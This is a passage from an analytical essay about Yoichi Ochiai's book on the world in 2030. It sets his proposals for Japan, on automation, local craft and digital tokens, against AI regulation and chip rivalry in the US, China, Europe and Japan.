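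Europe has also delayed some of its newer rules. Its AI Act of 2024 was to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had complained about costs, and the technical standards they needed were late. But the EU has not given up on regulation, since the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

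The United States has moved towards state direction. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and in August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies have needed licences since November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Because officials now decide who may rent a processor in a third country, "market-driven" describes the chip trade poorly.

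American businesses have meanwhile taken up Chinese AI. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as users. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own computers. These models appeal to businesses because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt.

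A company can use such a model without adopting the Chinese system of data control. If Airbnb runs one on American servers, its customers' data need not reach China. The model may still contain political censorship or hidden flaws from its training, and a business that builds on it depends on a Chinese company for the next version. The congressional report recommends keeping the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

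The old differences are clearest in disputes between governments and companies. In September 2025 an American judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and instead ordered it to share some search data with rivals. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its competition rules for large platforms, and both appealed to the EU's courts. When Chinese regulators intervened in 2020, Ant reorganised its business as they asked instead of going to court, and Jack Ma gave up control.

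## The course proposed for Japan and how the book was received

Neither the National Diet Library's contents list nor the publisher's one-line description gives the atlas's advice to Japan or shows which of the four models Ochiai wanted Japan to learn from. The proposals below come from the closest available sources, his 2018 book *Japan Revival Strategy* and his remarks at the Osaka seminar in March 2021, sixteen months after the atlas. They may differ from the atlas's own proposals.

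### A shrinking population as an opportunity

*Japan Revival Strategy* begins by rejecting *Ō-Bei*, the usual Japanese word for Europe and America. Ochiai argues that no such single place exists, and that Japan borrowed ill-fitting pieces from several countries while believing it was copying "the West". Distinguishing American from European digital models would follow naturally from this argument.

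The book's best-known argument is that Japan's ageing, shrinking population is an opportunity. It has three premises:

1. Japan is short of workers, so machines can fill empty posts and few people will resist them.
2. Other countries, including China, will age later and need the same machines, so Japan can sell them what it has tested at home.
3. With fewer children, the country can spend more on educating each one.

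Ochiai concluded that Japan should automate early and turn the results into an export industry. His proposal depends mainly on the exports, because without foreign buyers automation would do little more than make up for Japan's shortage of workers.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found in 2021 that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers than those without. But low resistance has not led to fast adoption. In a government survey for 2024, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China.

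The export premise has held up less well. China is ageing as Ochiai expected, but it builds many of its own machines. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Chinese manufacturers supplied more than half of those.

For individuals, Ochiai recommended holding several jobs at once. His model was the *hyakushō*, an old word for farmers that he took to mean people with a hundred trades. He also wanted people who make things to rank above those who only move money, and suggested a modern version of the Edo period's order of warriors, farmers, artisans and merchants. That order was hereditary, so it is a strange model for a society where people need to change jobs easily.

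Ochiai thought local governments could raise money by issuing digital tokens instead of relying on Tokyo. Yamakoshi, a mountain district of about 800 people in Niigata prefecture, tried something similar in December 2021 by selling digital artworks of its ornamental carp. Buyers became "digital villagers" who could vote on some local projects, and they soon outnumbered the residents. The sales brought in money and attention, but the district still has to persuade people to live there.

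The 2018 book has chapters on politics, education and work, so the atlas's wider scope is a change of subject. It is unclear from the contents lists whether Ochiai's advice also changed.

### Craft and local production

By 2021 Ochiai was looking to *mingei*, or folk craft, for something Japan could offer the world. The philosopher Muneyoshi Yanagi and two potters coined the word in 1925 for ordinary handmade objects such as bowls and baskets. Yanagi admired such objects because unknown craftspeople made them cheaply, in quantity and for everyday use.

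According to the report by 夢洲新産業・都市創造機構, Ochiai argued at the seminar that digital tools and open-source designs let people make things for their own community at very little expense, and he wanted more of this local production for local use. He then said that Japan has a philosophy of craft that it has never properly exported. In his account, the Meiji government had deliberately introduced the industrial revolution, which reached Japan late, and *mingei* was a second Arts and Crafts movement in response. With shops everywhere opening online stores, foreigners could buy the objects and discover the ideas behind them. He hoped that *mingei* would become Japan's next cultural export after Zen.

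The argument depends mainly on foreigners valuing *mingei* as they have valued Zen, since every country has access to cheap tools and online shops. Ochiai's evidence comes from a project with the economy ministry, for which he photographed objects from the Japan Folk Crafts Museum to show on large screens at the 2020 South by Southwest festival in Austin. When the pandemic stopped the festival, he streamed the work online, and foreign viewers took to its philosophy more readily than he had expected. This evidence is slight, because people who choose to watch such a stream are probably interested already.

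The market is also small. Annual production of Japan's officially designated traditional crafts fell from about ¥540 billion in the early 1980s to under ¥100 billion by 2020. To live on exports, a workshop usually needs high prices and a well-known name, but Yanagi valued *mingei* for being inexpensive and anonymous.

Yusuke Saraya, who runs a hygiene-products company with a factory in Uganda, pressed Ochiai on whether his inventions could become standard industrial products after the Expo. Ochiai replied that his company was already working with car and electronics makers and that its products would soon reach the public. He saw the Expo as a chance to set an example, but warned that the economy of Kansai, the region around Osaka, would need a much longer effort.

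Ochiai gave the state a limited role. He wanted to connect people in Nigeria and Japan at random, through digital figures and automatic translation, and thought the idea would fail as soon as the Japanese government chose which Nigerian to invite. He asked companies for helpers and goods instead of money. He encouraged individuals to make something interesting before they had spent much on it. He also wanted a society with some slack, where people could try odd things and apologise together if things went wrong. These proposals would suit small workshops and artists better than a large state programme would, but they don't amount to an industrial policy.

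At the seminar, Ochiai came closest to discussing the rivalry between the United States and China when he mentioned Clubhouse, an American app for live audio conversations. People in China had talked freely on it until they lost their connections a few weeks before. He suggested that the Expo might provide servers where people of any nationality could speak on equal terms, and admitted that this could take a lot of diplomacy. Japan would then act as a neutral host, a difficult role for an American ally, and China could block a server in Osaka as easily as one in California.

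Ochiai's public comments on AI in 2026 were about art. In the Real Sound interview about his novel, he said that individuality does not come through unless a person's life has some flavour. The idea is close to his interest in local craft, but he was not taking a position on Japan's place between the two powers.

### Japan's policy since 2019

Before the atlas came out, the Japanese government had made its own proposal to the digital powers. In January 2019 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called for "data free flow with trust", meaning that data should cross borders freely as long as people can rely on its protection. The United States, China and the EU all signed a declaration on digital trade at the G20 summit in Osaka that June. India, Indonesia and South Africa did not, and India in particular wanted to keep the right to store data at home.

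The slogan combined an American aim, free flow, with a European one, trust. It left open how much data protection a country could require without blocking trade. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for free-flow rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, and about 80 members produced a text in 2024 that left them out. Japan had more success with the EU. Their agreement, in force since July 2024, limits requirements that companies store data locally.

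Japan's Digital Agency opened in September 2021, after the pandemic showed how much of the government still ran on paper. In 2020, some towns asked residents to apply by post for a ¥100,000 relief payment because staff were checking the online applications by hand.

Some of Ochiai's interests also appear in slides that the Digital Agency (2021) published in its first month. They contrast an older digital policy, led by the state and companies and aimed at convenience, with one based on civic technology, in which residents use digital tools to improve their own towns. They also propose using data to pass on the skills of retiring farmers and small-business owners. At the seminar, Ochiai had praised the rebuilding of the Ise Shrine, in which carpenters build a new shrine beside the old one every 20 years, as a way of copying information without loss. The resemblance is not evidence that he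 influenced the agency, because Japanese volunteers had been promoting civic technology for years.

The slides warn that smart cities have failed around the world because public anxiety outweighed the gains in efficiency. The agency soon had the same problem with My Number, the national identity system. In 2023 officials found more than 8,000 cases in which someone's identity number was linked to another person's health insurance record. The government nevertheless stopped issuing the old insurance cards in December 2024.

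The agency also depended on foreign companies. It chose Amazon and Google for the government's shared cloud in 2021, and added Microsoft and Oracle a year later. The first Japanese provider, Sakura Internet, received only conditional approval in November 2023. Japan's privacy law is close enough to Europe's for data to flow between Japan and Europe, and much of Japan's public data is kept on American companies' systems.

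Japan's AI law took full effect in September 2025. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister, ordered a national plan and asked companies to cooperate. The cabinet adopted the plan that December, aiming for 80% of the public to use AI eventually. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked the social media company X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from making sexualised pictures of real people. Under the AI law, officials could investigate and give guidance, but they could not fine a company that refused.

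That approach has defenders. In *アジアが加速するAI国家戦略*, a commentary for Newsweek's Japanese edition, Mark Esposito and Bruno Sergi (2026) suggest that the speed at which AI spreads through society may matter more to competitiveness than regulation does. They count Japan among the Asian countries racing to spread it, along with China, which aims for 90% adoption of AI agents and new devices by 2030. If they are right, Japan's light regulation helps, but the country started well behind. Distrust can also slow adoption, as the trouble with My Number showed, so weak protection may take away some of the speed Japan hopes to gain.

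### Scale or craft in AI

By 2026 Japanese business writers were arguing about craft in terms close to Ochiai's. Katsuya Uenoyama (2026), in *｢米中AI｣に規模では勝てない日本の《職人技》という活路*, divides AI into a game of scale and a game of craftsmanship. He accepts that Japan cannot beat the United States and China at the first but thinks it has a chance at the second, and asks whether it could produce a Walkman for the AI age. The comparison is useful because Sony made a small, reliable machine that changed how people used recorded music and the cassette, neither of which it had invented. But Sony owned its factories and could buy parts from many suppliers, while a Japanese company that builds on a foreign AI model depends on the model's developer for prices and updates.

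The Tokyo company Sakana AI has tried to avoid the problem of scale by combining existing models instead of training the largest ones. Toyo Keizai Online's *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】* (2026), an interview with Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, puts the company's value at about ¥400 billion. Investors evidently think the approach can make money, though it works only if other companies keep supplying good models.

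Kyogoku (2026), in *AI秩序を決する米中競争が始まる！*, asks whether Japan will choose America's closed models or China's open ones. Most companies can use both, as American firms already do, with a closed model for some work and an open one run on their own computers for the rest. The choice is harder for the defence ministry or a power company, which must consider who could cut off or tamper with the model.

Craft exports alone would not pay for Japan's digital imports. In 2024 the country spent about ¥6.7 trillion more on foreign digital services, such as cloud computing and online advertising, than it earned from selling its own abroad. Popular culture is a more promising export than crafts. Foreign sales of Japanese games, animation and other content reached about ¥5.8 trillion in 2023, though the two figures cover different kinds of income, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other.

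Yoshitaka Sugihara's *2030年の日本の幸運な姿*, a presentation for the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan, includes games and virtual characters among the country's digital strengths and also lists robotics, cars, good public infrastructure and young people with an aptitude for mathematics and science. Sugihara hopes that by 2030 Japan will have many software and AI specialists and manufacturers that make full use of machine learning. The programme is more conventional than Ochiai's and relies on industries that already earn a great deal abroad. Its weak point is that Japan has been short of such specialists for years.

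The government is also still pursuing scale. It has committed more than ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a company that plans to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027.

### Readers and critics

Ochiai had a large readership before the atlas appeared. The introduction to a 2018 conversation between Ochiai and Kosuke Minowa, who edited his *Japan Revival Strategy* (Gentosha), describes that book as a bestseller. Its success helps to explain why SB Creative would publish a long, heavily annotated book for general readers, but it is not evidence of how many copies the atlas sold.

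The best-documented response to the atlas is *【注釈リスト】2030年の世界地図帳*, a reader's collection of links for chapter 1. The compiler had read the main text once and was struck by how much information a single chapter contained. They thought many of the sources were worth reading in the original and planned to go through them before rereading the book.

That is high praise for a popular book, and the notes deserve some of it, because they let readers check a forecast against its source. But the compiler did not judge the quality of the sources, and many came from companies with something to sell. One enthusiastic reader's response in the first week also doesn't show how well the book sold or what professional reviewers thought of it. Tanabe doubted that Ochiai had an adequate answer to inequality and old age. This is a serious academic criticism, but Tanabe's paper concerns *Digital Nature*. The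 paper came out in the same year as the atlas, whose second chapter takes up inequality.
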